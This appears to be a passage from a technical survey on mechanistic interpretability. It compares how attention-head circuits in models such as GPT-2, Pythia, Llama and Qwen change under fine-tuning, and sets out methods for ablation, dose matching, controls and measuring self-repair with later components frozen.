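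To test whether the overall algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues then used path patching to measure how much each step of the IOI circuit depended on the expected type of head. The name-movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect at the checkpoints they tested, and most other scores were above 50%. None of the scores shifted sharply when individual heads gained or lost a role, so the type of head stayed important even when its members changed.

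Comparing head 4.6 before and after 30 billion tokens would therefore correctly show a large change in that head, but it would be wrong to infer that the model had found a new way to do the task. The same could happen in fine-tuning, and head 10.10 suggests that it sometimes does.

Tigges and colleagues think self-repair might help keep performance stable through these exchanges, but they left that question to future work. In ablation studies, self-repair happens within a single run of a model with fixed weights, whereas a head takes over during training because the weights have changed. The two could be connected if the new head had previously been a backup for the old one. One could test this by ablating the old head shortly before it loses its role and checking whether its eventual successor responds.

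The effect of a suppressing head also varies between models. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression lowers the IOI margin because it acts on the correct name. In the Pythia circuits that Tigges and colleagues analysed, it raised the margin because the heads mainly suppressed the wrong name. A researcher therefore has to measure whether a suppressing head lowers the margin in each checkpoint, rather than infer this from the head's label.

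### The entity-tracking circuit

When Prakash and colleagues ablated every head outside the base model's 72-head circuit, they were testing sufficiency, meaning whether those heads can do the task alone. They used mean ablation, left the MLPs running, and ran the test on the base model and three fine-tuned versions:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | 72-head circuit | Share of accuracy kept |
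|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with low-rank updates | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights trainable | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of 1% or less. This is strong evidence that the original heads can still produce most of the model's accuracy after fine-tuning.

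This test is less exposed to self-repair than ablating a single head, because it ablates every head outside the circuit, so none of them can act as a backup. The remaining heads and the MLPs can still compensate, and the scores do not measure how much of the circuit's accuracy depends on that compensation.

Heads that oppose the correct answer are a larger concern. Prakash and colleagues kept only heads that improved performance when they pruned the circuit, so their test ablated any opposing heads. If fine-tuning strengthened such heads, as it did in GPT-2 small, removing them would help the circuit more in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. The 72 heads could then score well partly because the test had removed the heads that opposed them. Prakash and colleagues did not measure this effect, so the figures of 88% and 89% may overstate how much of the intact fine-tuned models' performance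 the 72 heads account for.

Compensation also complicates the claim that fine-tuning added components. Some of the heads that joined the circuits of the arithmetic models may have been dormant backups in Llama-7B that began contributing after fine-tuning, as head 10.10 did. Fine-tuning would then have brought them into the active circuit without giving them a new ability. One could test for this by ablating the original circuit in Llama-7B and checking whether the heads that later joined it respond.

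The conclusion that the mechanism stayed the same is better supported than the claim about added components, because it does not rest on ablation alone. Prakash and colleagues transferred activations between prompts that differed in one respect, such as the position of the correct object, and found that each group of heads carried the same kind of information in all four models. Transferring the outputs of certain heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B also improved its accuracy. A change in compensation could alter the sizes of these effects, but is unlikely to make a head carry position information in every model.

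### Reasoning heads after further training

Park and colleagues reached a different conclusion about models trained for mathematical reasoning. They compared the 56-head circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the circuits found after three kinds of further training. They counted 32 emergent heads after distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), 34 after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and 19 or 20, depending on the dataset, after reinforcement learning with GRPO. GRPO generates several answers to each problem and rewards those that score better than the rest of the group.

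Park and colleagues' zero-ablation results for the distilled models appear below as percentages of correct answers. The benchmarks are the two AIME contests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and problems from the AMC, an easier mathematics contest. For comparison, they also ablated heads that appeared only in the base model's circuit and heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

| Distilled model | Heads ablated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
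|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base-model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | Trivia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base-model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | Trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, ablating the emergent reasoning heads lowered every score, but ablating the base-model heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more, and ablating the trivia heads had the largest effect. In the larger model, ablating the emergent reasoning heads raised three of the four scores. These results do not show that the emergent reasoning heads are especially important for reasoning.

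Park and colleagues did not measure the heads' direct effects or how later components responded, so several explanations remain possible. The 7B model might make little use of these heads, or it might compensate well for their loss. Ablation could also have little effect on the benchmark score because a model that writes a long solution can recover from an error several sentences later, even if no later component compensated for the ablated heads at the token where the error occurred.

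Zero ablation also makes the smaller model's results harder to interpret. Setting a head to zero removes whatever constant signal it normally supplies, so the collapse after ablating the trivia heads may reflect general damage. Park and colleagues tried mean ablation in a pilot experiment on the AMC problems. The score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they ablated five reasoning heads or five base-model heads. They chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation barely separated the groups, but it may have done so because the groups did not differ much in importance. In an appendix, they describe large drops under zero ablation only as evidence that a model needs the heads when they are removed completely. The main text goes further and claims strong causal evidence for new circuits.

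The supervised fine-tuning experiment gives the clearest reason to doubt that the heads were new. Ablating the emergent heads reduced the AMC score from 38.5 to 0.05 and the score on MATH, another set of competition problems, from 56.0 to 0.1. The paper lists these results under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the scores without ablation are those of the model before fine-tuning. So the ablation seems to have disabled the base model, whose circuit supposedly lacked these heads. If so, the heads were already essential before fine-tuning, and the search had missed them or scored them below its threshold.

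Park and colleagues also ablated reasoning heads in the base model, which allows a rough comparison before and after distillation. Ablation lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AMC score by 2.9 points before distillation and 7.2 after. It lowered the AIME 2024 score by 4.3 points before and 3.4 after. If the same heads were ablated in both models, the AMC results suggest that distillation made them more important, while the AIME results suggest that it made them slightly less important. A change in compensation could also explain either difference, and the AIME drops are small enough to be noise.

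The circuits are not strictly comparable either. Park and colleagues built each model's circuit from that model's own style of answer, using the other model's answer as the corrupted prompt. A head could therefore enter the circuit because the text had changed, even if it worked the same way in both models.

The paper uses the word "compensatory" for something other than self-repair. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, and its circuit included many more heads when it answered without doing so. Park and colleagues suggest that the additional heads compensate for the missing reasoning. Ablating some of them raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6 and lowered the AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4. No component had been ablated when these heads became active, so the result is little evidence of how the model would respond to losing one.

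During reinforcement learning with GRPO, heads repeatedly entered and left the circuit, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tries out heads and discards those that do not help. Some of the turnover could instead come from heads close to the threshold whose scores shift as other components change, or from roles passing between heads, as they did in Pythia. Measuring each head's direct effect and repair fraction at the same checkpoints would help separate these explanations, but Park and colleagues measured neither. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens compensation.

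## Matching the ablation, the prompts and the measure across checkpoints

Two checkpoints can give different ablation results just because the experiments differed. Park and colleagues, for example, gave each model text in its own style, so the prompts changed along with the weights. Researchers need to remove the same thing, to the same degree, on the same prompts, and use a measure of damage that means the same in both checkpoints.

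### Removing the right thing

In GPT-2, each attention layer concatenates its heads' outputs into one vector. An output projection matrix then mixes them, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. To remove one head, the code has to overwrite that head's slice of the vector before the projection. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes existing code that instead overwrote a slice of the same size after the projection, which removes a mixture of all the heads.

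Huang compared the faulty and correct ablations in GPT-2 small on a copying task, where the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects of the two ablations had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

The faulty code gives repeatable results, so the error doesn't look like noise. Checking the input to that layer's output projection with the ablation in place reveals the error, because the input should be zero in the chosen slice and unchanged everywhere else.

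### Choosing a replacement value

A head's output is the sum of its average over prompts and a part that varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, as Park and colleagues point out, whereas mean ablation removes only the varying part. If fine-tuning increases the average without changing the varying part, the drop in the margin may grow under zero ablation and stay the same under mean ablation.

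Zero ablation also tends to shrink the residual stream more than mean or resample ablation does, which makes the final normalisation amplify what remains. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation amplified the surviving logits in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. But for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the normalisation by similar amounts.

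These percentages count tokens and don't measure the size of the effect. Rushing and Nanda note that ablating a last-layer head can reduce the length of the residual stream by around 5%, which would amplify the surviving logits by about 5%. That restores 0.16 logits if the surviving margin is 3, and 0.58 if it is 11, as it might be in a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model would seem to repair itself more, although no head or MLP had responded differently. Recording the ratio σ/σ′ in both checkpoints, or holding the normalisation fixed, can detect this.

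Li and Janson separate two ways in which an ablation does damage. It deletes information about the prompt, and the replacement value may also mislead later components, which they call spoofing. Their optimal ablation reduces spoofing by using the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M_A(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on prompt x, M_A(x, a) is its prediction with component A's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output.

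One comparison of ablation methods covered all attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. It used counterfactual ablation as a reference because this method disturbs the rest of the prompt very little. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different random names.

| Ablation | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of damage under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
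|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation did about a ninth as much damage as zero ablation. It is a good way to measure how well each checkpoint could do without a head. It is less suitable for measuring compensation, because later components respond during the search, and the search may settle on the constant that makes them compensate most. The search also has to be repeated in each checkpoint, and it may work better in one than in the other.

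The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter this much. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems reduced performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference within the spread between test samples. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when they removed selected components. But when only those components were kept and all others were replaced, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampling. Oskin attributes this gap to zeros also deleting the components that oppose the answer, which is a concern for the circuit test by Prakash and colleagues too.

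For most comparisons, it is safer to ablate with activations from a counterfactual prompt or a mean over matched prompts, and to check the result with a second method. Each checkpoint needs its own mean, computed from the same reference prompts at the same token position. If the drop grows after fine-tuning under one method but shrinks under the other, the result depends on the ablation and is weak evidence about the head.

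### Matching the strength

The same replacement value can remove different amounts of the signal in two checkpoints. On the dose scale introduced earlier, +1 is a component's normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is its value on the opposite prompt. Suppose a single number describes a head's activation, such as its output along the direction that separates the two answers. The example below applies zero ablation in two checkpoints, and a later counterweight has a slope γ of −0.6 in both.

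| | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the prompt, a | 4 | 4 |
| Activation on the opposite prompt, a′ | −2 | 0 |
| Midpoint, m | 1 | 2 |
| Contrast, Δ = a′ − a | −6 | −4 |
| Dose of zero ablation, 2m/Δ | −1/3 | −1 |
| Rise in the counterweight's contribution, γ(λ − 1) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Zero ablation moves the activation from 4 to 0 in both checkpoints. In the base model, that is two-thirds of the way to its value on the opposite prompt, and in the fine-tuned model it is all the way. The apparent compensation is 50% larger after fine-tuning, although γ is the same.

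To give both checkpoints the same dose:

1. Run both prompts of each pair in each checkpoint, and record a and a′.
2. Calculate m and Δ from that checkpoint's own activations.
3. Choose a dose λ and set the activation to m − λΔ/2.
4. Leave out any pair whose contrast is close to zero in either checkpoint.

At a dose of 0, this sets the activation to 1 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. The counterweight's contribution rises by 0.6 in both models. The formula in step 3 also works when a and a′ are a head's whole output vectors.

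Equal doses compare the checkpoints per unit of task signal, but other scales are also reasonable. In the example, a γ of −0.6 means the counterweight responds by 0.2 logits per unit of activation in the base model and by 0.3 in the fine-tuned one. If the response had stayed at 0.2 after fine-tuning, γ would have shrunk from −0.6 to −0.4, and zero ablation would have produced a rise of 0.8 in both checkpoints. Reporting both Δ and γ shows which of them changed.

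The repair fraction ρ is less sensitive to the dose, because the ratio of the compensation to the removed direct effect stays the same as long as both grow in proportion to the change in dose. This fails beyond a dose of −1, where most of the later units that Ahmad and colleagues measured stopped responding in proportion.

Researchers can work out the doses of a standard ablation after running it. Ahmad and colleagues show that the average dose of a mean ablation is 2q − 1, where q is the share of reference prompts that have the same answer as the tested prompt. If q is 70%, the average dose is 0.4, so the ablation leaves a good part of the signal in place. With resampling, the variance of the dose ranged from 1.35 to 2.48 in their data, so a single replacement per prompt gives a very noisy measurement.

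A plot of each pair's compensation against its dose shows whether ablation strength is the problem. If the points from both checkpoints fall on the same line but cluster at different doses, the experiment ablated one checkpoint more strongly than the other.

Matched doses can still move activations by different distances. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction between a patched component and the rest of the model. The limit is proportional to how far the component's output moves between the two prompts times how far everything that bypasses the component moves. If fine-tuning doubles both distances, the limit quadruples. A difference that appears only at strong doses may come from this kind of interaction, so the comparison is worth repeating at a mild dose such as +½.

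### Choosing the prompts

An item is useful only if both intact checkpoints answer it correctly, since otherwise the margin is negative before the ablation and a drop is hard to interpret. Ahmad and colleagues had 598 usable pairs of statements for the instruction-tuned Mistral, but only 423 once the base version also had to be right. Testing each checkpoint on all the items it answered correctly would have kept more data, but the tuned model's set would have contained harder items. If an apparent effect of fine-tuning disappears on the items both checkpoints answered correctly, it comes from this difference between the sets. These shared items over-represent what is easy for the weaker checkpoint, so the items that only one checkpoint answers correctly deserve a separate analysis.

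The wording of the prompts also has to match across checkpoints. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added short sentences such as "Mary was happy" to IOI prompts and tested GPT-2 small without changing its weights.

| Prompt | Margin of the full model | Margin of the IOI circuit alone | Circuit / full model |
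|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| One added mention of the correct name | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Two added mentions | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The last column nearly triples, mostly because the full model's margin falls. The circuit does well on the longer prompts partly because mean ablation cut the paths that would have carried the information that the correct name was also repeated, so the circuit went on suppressing only the wrong name. If a researcher had used one wording for the base model and another for the fine-tuned one, these numbers would have looked like a large effect of training. Running a single checkpoint on both wordings shows how much the wording alone changes them.

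Chat templates make matching harder. An instruction-tuned model normally receives its input with markers that separate the user's turn from its own. These markers shift token positions, give heads more tokens to attend to, and change the position at which the model starts its answer. A base model may never have learned what they mean. Leaving them out, as Ahmad and colleagues did, gives the tuned model input in an unusual format, so it is better to run both checkpoints in both formats where possible. If the tuned model's result differs between formats as much as it differs from the base model's, the format could explain the difference between checkpoints.

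The answer tokens also need checking, because one checkpoint may assign more probability to "True" and the other to "true". Averaging over spellings, as in the true/false experiments, solves this if the tokenizer encodes each spelling as a single token. If the listed answers have a low total probability in one checkpoint, the margin may no longer reflect that model's likely output. For longer answers, both checkpoints should process the same fixed text, because freely generated answers soon diverge.

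### Choosing the measure

Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. Huang tested GPT-2 small on simple additions, which it always got wrong, and on the copying task, where its accuracy was 99.5%. No ablation could have lowered its accuracy on the additions, and an ablation could have made it less confident on the copying task without changing its accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer could rise or fall on both tasks.

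Probability has a similar ceiling, which matters more after fine-tuning. Suppose an ablation lowers the IOI margin by 2 logits in both GPT-2 small, where the margin starts at 3.5, and a fine-tuned version, where it starts at 11.56. Counting only the two names, the probability of the correct one falls from 97% to 82% in the original model and stays above 99.99% in the fine-tuned one. Measured by probability, the ablation would appear to have almost no effect on the fine-tuned model, even though it lowered the logit margin equally in both.

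The logit margin avoids this ceiling and is unaffected by shifting all logits equally, which would not change the probabilities either. Rushing and Nanda studied single logits, so they had to subtract the average logit to remove such shifts. The log-probability is still worth reporting, because an ablation can leave the margin intact while moving probability to a third answer.

But absolute drops in the margin are hard to compare when the intact margins differ. If fine-tuning tripled every component's contribution, every drop would triple too, without any head becoming more important relative to the others. To see the effect of dividing each drop by the intact margin, suppose the four constructed checkpoints have the intact margins below, and all their compensation comes from dormant backups, which don't affect those margins.

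| Checkpoint | Intact margin | Direct effect p | p / margin | Drop L | L / margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% | 1.0 | 25% |
| A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| B | 12.5 | 7.5 | 60% | 2.5 | 20% |
| C | 8.0 | 6.0 | 75% | 1.0 | 12.5% |

In B, the absolute drop is two and a half times that of the base model, but it has fallen from 25% to 20% of the margin. Both results are correct, because head h's contribution in logits has grown, but the rest of the model's contribution has grown even more. Instruction tuning produced a similar split between the two measures in the counterweights of Qwen and Mistral.

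Dividing by the margin doesn't remove the confound caused by compensation. In A, the drop rises on both scales even though the head's contribution is unchanged. A ratio can also change just because its denominator does, as happened on the IOI prompts with added sentences. Readers therefore need the intact and ablated values as well as the ratio. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which ablates heads in models of several sizes, gives both the change from each intact model and the absolute scores.

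### Noise within a checkpoint

Since both checkpoints get the same prompts, it is natural to analyse the difference between their drops on each prompt. Suppose the drops across 200 prompts have a standard deviation of 1 logit in each checkpoint and a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.045 logits if the drops are paired by prompt and 0.10 if they are not. However, prompts built from the same template are not independent, so with 15 templates, a bootstrap (repeatedly resampling the data to estimate the uncertainty) should resample whole templates, or the interval will be too narrow.

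Repair fractions for single tokens are much less stable. If a head's direct effect on a token is 0.05 and the logit shifts by 0.10 for other reasons, ρ is 2. Capping such values, as Rushing and Nanda did for their estimate of normalisation, can create a false difference between checkpoints. For example, ρ might be 1 on every token in one checkpoint, but 0 on half the tokens and 2 on the rest in the other. Both averages are 1, but capping ρ between 0 and 1 lowers the second to 0.5. A ratio of averages avoids both problems, provided the average direct effect is clearly different from zero.

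Restricting the analysis to tokens where the head has a high direct effect also helps, but the checkpoint used to select them can bias the comparison. Tokens selected for their high values in the base model will tend to have lower values in almost any other checkpoint, so the head will seem to have weakened. Selecting them in the fine-tuned model would make it seem to have strengthened. If the direction of the change depends on which checkpoint was used for selection, the change is an artefact.

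The same applies to choosing heads. Gong and colleagues scored possible backup heads on 96 IOI prompts and tested them on 96 others, so that a head could not pass merely because it scored well by chance on the first set.

### Controls for the effect of training

Using more prompts makes the result for one pair of checkpoints more precise, but it can't show whether another training run on the same data would have done the same. A claim about what a kind of fine-tuning does needs several runs with different random seeds, and the uncertainty then depends on the number of runs, not the number of prompts. Ye trained small transformers with one recipe and ten seeds, and they differed widely in how well they tolerated the loss of a single component. If the runs disagree about the sign of the change, narrow error bars from one run are weak evidence about the effect of that kind of fine-tuning.

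A second control is to fine-tune the base model on unrelated data, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate. Unrelated training can also affect performance on the task. In experiments by Chhabra and colleagues, fine-tuning on instruction data raised GPT-2 small's IOI margin. If ρ changes as much in the control model as in the one trained on the task, the task data probably did not cause the change.

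Fine-tuning may also change how sensitive a model is to ablation in general, and detecting this requires ablating other heads too. Huang compared the five most important heads on the copying task with 1,000 random sets of five. On new prompts, removing one of the chosen heads lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for the random sets. It was less clear that the effect was specific to copying, because the chosen heads also affected addition and the p-value for a special role in copying rose from 0.078 to 0.274 in a larger run. Huang built the random sets by averaging the effects of single ablations, so they don't show how the model would respond to losing five heads at once.

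One random set of heads is not enough. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads lowered performance on the school maths problems by 6% on average, with a standard deviation almost as large.

Random heads are also a weak baseline, because ablating most heads has little effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used a stricter baseline, the circuits for other tasks, in five models that included base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. With one method of finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits for other tasks. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. A larger ablation effect after fine-tuning could therefore reflect damage to components that many tasks share.

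A stricter control uses heads whose removal does about as much general damage as removing the heads under study. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) contains an example, although it matched its control set only by size. In a fully trained model, ablating four selected heads raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.82 and cut accuracy on the task of interest from 84% to 15%. Ablating four other heads in the same layer raised the loss almost as much, to 1.80, but left accuracy at 85%, so general damage can't explain the drop to 15%.

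To compare checkpoints, one would choose several such sets in the base model and ablate the same sets in the fine-tuned model. If their drops grow by the same factor as the drop for h, the fine-tuned model has become more sensitive overall. The prompts used to match the damage should differ from those used to measure the drops, because sets picked for an unusually large effect tend to have a smaller one on new prompts.

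Control heads are needed at every checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked the effect of ablating selected heads over the pretraining of Pythia models. In one comparison, removing these heads lowered performance earlier in training, but by the end it had no more effect than removing baseline heads.

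## Measuring effects with later components held fixed

Even if a researcher matches the prompts and the ablation across checkpoints, ablating a head gives only one drop per checkpoint, which combines the head's contribution with the response of all later components. To separate the two, the researcher can ablate the head twice, once with later components frozen at their outputs from the unablated run and once with them free to respond.

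For one checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on the prompt. Store the margin, the output of every component after the head, and the scale σ of the final normalisation.
2. Ablate the head, overwrite all later outputs with the stored ones, and divide by the stored σ. The fall in the margin is the frozen drop.
3. Ablate the head again with the same replacement value, and let everything after it recompute. The fall in the margin is the free drop.
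4. Subtract the free drop from the frozen drop. The difference is the amount that the rest of the model restored. Divide it by the frozen drop to get the repair fraction ρ.

The researcher then repeats these steps in the other checkpoint, using that checkpoint's own stored outputs. If the head acts at the final token position, the researcher only needs to freeze the outputs of later components at that position. In GPT-2, these components include the MLP in the head's own layer, because it runs after the head. To test the code, the researcher can freeze everything without ablating the head, which should reproduce the intact margin.

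### The frozen-versus-free table

Comparing two checkpoints gives four numbers, a frozen and a free drop for each. In the constructed example, they come from the base row and one of the other rows:

| Checkpoint | Frozen drop | Free drop | Restored | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2/3 |
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| B | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2/3 |
| C | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5/6 |

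The frozen drops distinguish A from B, and C from the base model, which the free drops alone could not do. In A, the frozen drop is the same as in the base model, so the head contributes as much as before and only the compensation has weakened. In B, both drops are two and a half times as large as in the base model, as expected if the head became stronger and later components kept restoring the same share. In C, the frozen drop has doubled, but compensation has also strengthened, so an ordinary ablation shows no change.

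If ablating a head with later components frozen causes a larger drop after fine-tuning, the head's own weights may still be unchanged. The head may write more towards the answer because earlier components now give it a clearer input.

All four numbers come from the same prompts, so each bootstrap iteration should resample the prompts once and recompute all four from that sample. This gives one interval for the change in the frozen drop and another for the change in ρ.

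### Direct logit attribution

With σ fixed, the frozen drop under zero ablation equals the head's direct logit attribution. One intact run therefore gives the frozen drops of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and only the free drops need separate ablation runs.

Attributions must include σ, the scale used in the final normalisation, to be comparable across checkpoints. Wang and colleagues left this normalisation out when they plotted how strongly each head wrote towards a name, because approximating it was complicated and gave similar results. Leaving it out does little harm within one model, but it can distort comparisons between checkpoints. If fine-tuning made both a head's output and the whole residual stream 25% longer, the unscaled score would rise by 25% while the head's direct effect stayed the same.

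Direct logit attribution is also less informative for components far from the output. It measures a component's direct contribution to the answer's logit, but early components mostly write information for later ones to use. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies of self-repair, which all relied on direct logit attribution, found compensating components only in late layers.

Even a large attribution can be misleading if later components erase what the head wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this in a four-layer transformer, where some heads consistently remove the output of earlier heads. The suggested reason is memory management, in which later components free up limited room in the residual stream by removing information the model no longer uses.

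If temporary information that later components remove happens to favour the answer, the drop measured with those components frozen includes a contribution that never reaches the output. If fine-tuning then weakened this removal, the result would look like checkpoint A.

### Path patching

Path patching measures a head's effect along chosen routes through the model. Wang and colleagues introduced it for the IOI circuit, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents it as a formalism for claims about where in a model a behaviour is located. The researcher chooses a sender, such as one head, and one or more receivers, such as the final residual stream or the queries that determine where the name-movers attend. In the version used by Wang and colleagues, the steps are:

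1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt without the relevant information, and record all outputs. For IOI, the second prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its output from the second prompt and every other head frozen. Let the MLPs and normalisation recompute, and record what the receivers would now compute.
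3. Run the original prompt once more with the receivers set to these recorded values, and let everything after them recompute. The change in the margin is the effect along the chosen route.

Path patching with the final residual stream as the receiver gives nearly the frozen drop, but it lets the MLPs respond to the ablation, which can distort a comparison of checkpoints. Suppose the MLPs supply 1.0 of the 2.0 logits that self-repair restores in the base model and none of the 0.5 it restores in checkpoint A. Path patching would give an effect of 2.0 in the base model and 3.0 in A, so the head would seem to have grown stronger. Freezing the MLPs as well gives 3.0 in both.

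With an earlier receiver, compensation can also occur in the last step. If the receivers are the name-movers' queries, the backup and negative name-movers can change their outputs in response when the name-movers' output changes. Excluding compensation from the comparison therefore requires freezing those heads in the last step too.

*The Same But Different* (2024), which used path patching to compare models trained in different languages, notes that path patching alone only identifies which heads are important. If a path has equal effects in two checkpoints, the heads on it could still be doing different things, so the researcher also needs to examine where they attend and what they write.

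### Freezing only the normalisation

To measure how much of the repair comes from rescaling and how much from components that respond to the ablation, a researcher can ablate the head with every later component frozen but let σ change. The difference between this drop and the drop when σ is frozen too is the effect of rescaling alone. Rushing and Nanda made this comparison when they identified rescaling as a source of self-repair.

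The opposite experiment lets the components respond and freezes the normalisation. The two experiments can give different results because rescaling multiplies the margin that remains after the ablation. In the base model of the constructed example, the intact margin is 4.0, and the ablation reduces it to 1.0 if later components are frozen or 3.0 if they are free to respond. If the ablation also shrinks the residual stream enough to amplify the margin by 5%, rescaling adds 0.05 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. A comparison between checkpoints therefore needs to use the same order of freezing for both.

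Rescaling can have opposite effects in different models. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed the primary neurons to their strongest dose (−7) on true statements, the final normalisation amplified the surviving signals by about 16% in Llama and weakened them by 11% in Qwen. To compare two checkpoints that differed in this way, researchers would need to freeze σ.

Freezing the normalisation also makes it easier to tell which heads compensate. When Gong and colleagues froze it after ablating the name-movers, the average growth in importance of heads other than the documented backups fell below zero. Rescaling had therefore made some unrelated heads look like weak backups.

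### Freezing one suspected compensator at a time

The frozen-versus-free table shows that compensation has changed but not which component is responsible. Gong and colleagues measure the repair due to a single component by freezing only that one:

repair(u | S) = m(ablate S) − m(ablate S, freeze u)

Here S is the primary component or set of components, u is the suspected compensator, and m is the margin. The measure is positive if u's response to the ablation helps maintain the margin.

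Suppose the head h in the constructed example has two backups, u and v:

| Margin | Base | A |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ablate h | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ablate h, freeze u | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Ablate h, freeze v | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Ablate h, freeze u and v | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the base model, u supplies 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 logits of repair and v supplies 0.6. In checkpoint A, they supply 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. u therefore accounts for most of the lost repair.

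The two repairs add up to the total here only because neither backup responds to the other. When compensating components do respond to each other, as in Pythia-1B, a low value for one can mean either that it repairs little or that another can replace it.

The reverse test helps decide between these. The researcher freezes everything after h, then releases only u and measures how much the margin recovers. If releasing u alone restores far more of the margin than u seemed to supply when the other components were free, those components can probably substitute for u.

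A component can supply repair even if it still lowers the margin for the correct answer after the ablation. In Qwen, neuron 13033 in layer 27 lowered the margin on true statements by 2.86 logits in the intact model. With the primary neurons at a dose of −1, Ahmad and colleagues gave this neuron its value from the false statement, and the margin rose from 1.12 to 1.50, so the neuron had still been lowering the margin, but by only 0.38. Freezing it at its intact output should bring back much of the original reduction, so its repair by the formula above should be positive.

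The formula doesn't use the direct effect of S, so it also works for primary components that act through later heads. Gong and colleagues applied it to name-mover and S-inhibition heads on the IOI task, and to induction and duplicate-token heads on sequences of repeated tokens.

### Heads that work through other heads

Freezing all later components is misleading for S-inhibition heads, which influence the answer mainly by changing where the name-movers attend. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with the outputs they produce when the two names swap roles, and the margin went from 3.55 to −3.16. Full freezing would have hidden nearly all of this effect, because the name-movers would have kept attending to the original name.

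For such a head, the researcher can let the name-movers respond and freeze everything else. The example below adds an S-inhibition head, s, to the constructed base model and checkpoint A. Each number is the drop in the margin when s is ablated.

| Later components free to respond | Base | A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Name-movers only | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| All | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The middle row shows that s influences the name-movers' contribution equally in both checkpoints. The other components restore 0.8 logits in the base model and 0.2 in A, so the checkpoints differ in compensation. Comparing only the first and last rows gives a "repair" of −0.7 in the base model and −1.3 in A, which would make it seem that later components depend more on s after fine-tuning.

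The result depends on which heads the researcher lets respond, and the right choice may differ between checkpoints. For example, if only the three original name-movers can respond, the experiment would miss any influence that an S-inhibition head has through head 10.10, the backup that became a name-mover during fine-tuning on IOI. It is therefore worth running each checkpoint twice, once with the base model's list of name-movers and once with the fine-tuned model's list.

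It can also be unclear whether a response is part of the head's normal influence or compensation for its loss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the negative name-movers depend on the S-inhibition heads too. In the intact model, ablating negative name-mover 10.7 raised the margin by 1.25. With S-inhibition head 8.6 already ablated, the same ablation raised the margin by only 0.62. The effect of ablating negative name-mover 11.10 also halved, from 0.83 to 0.41.

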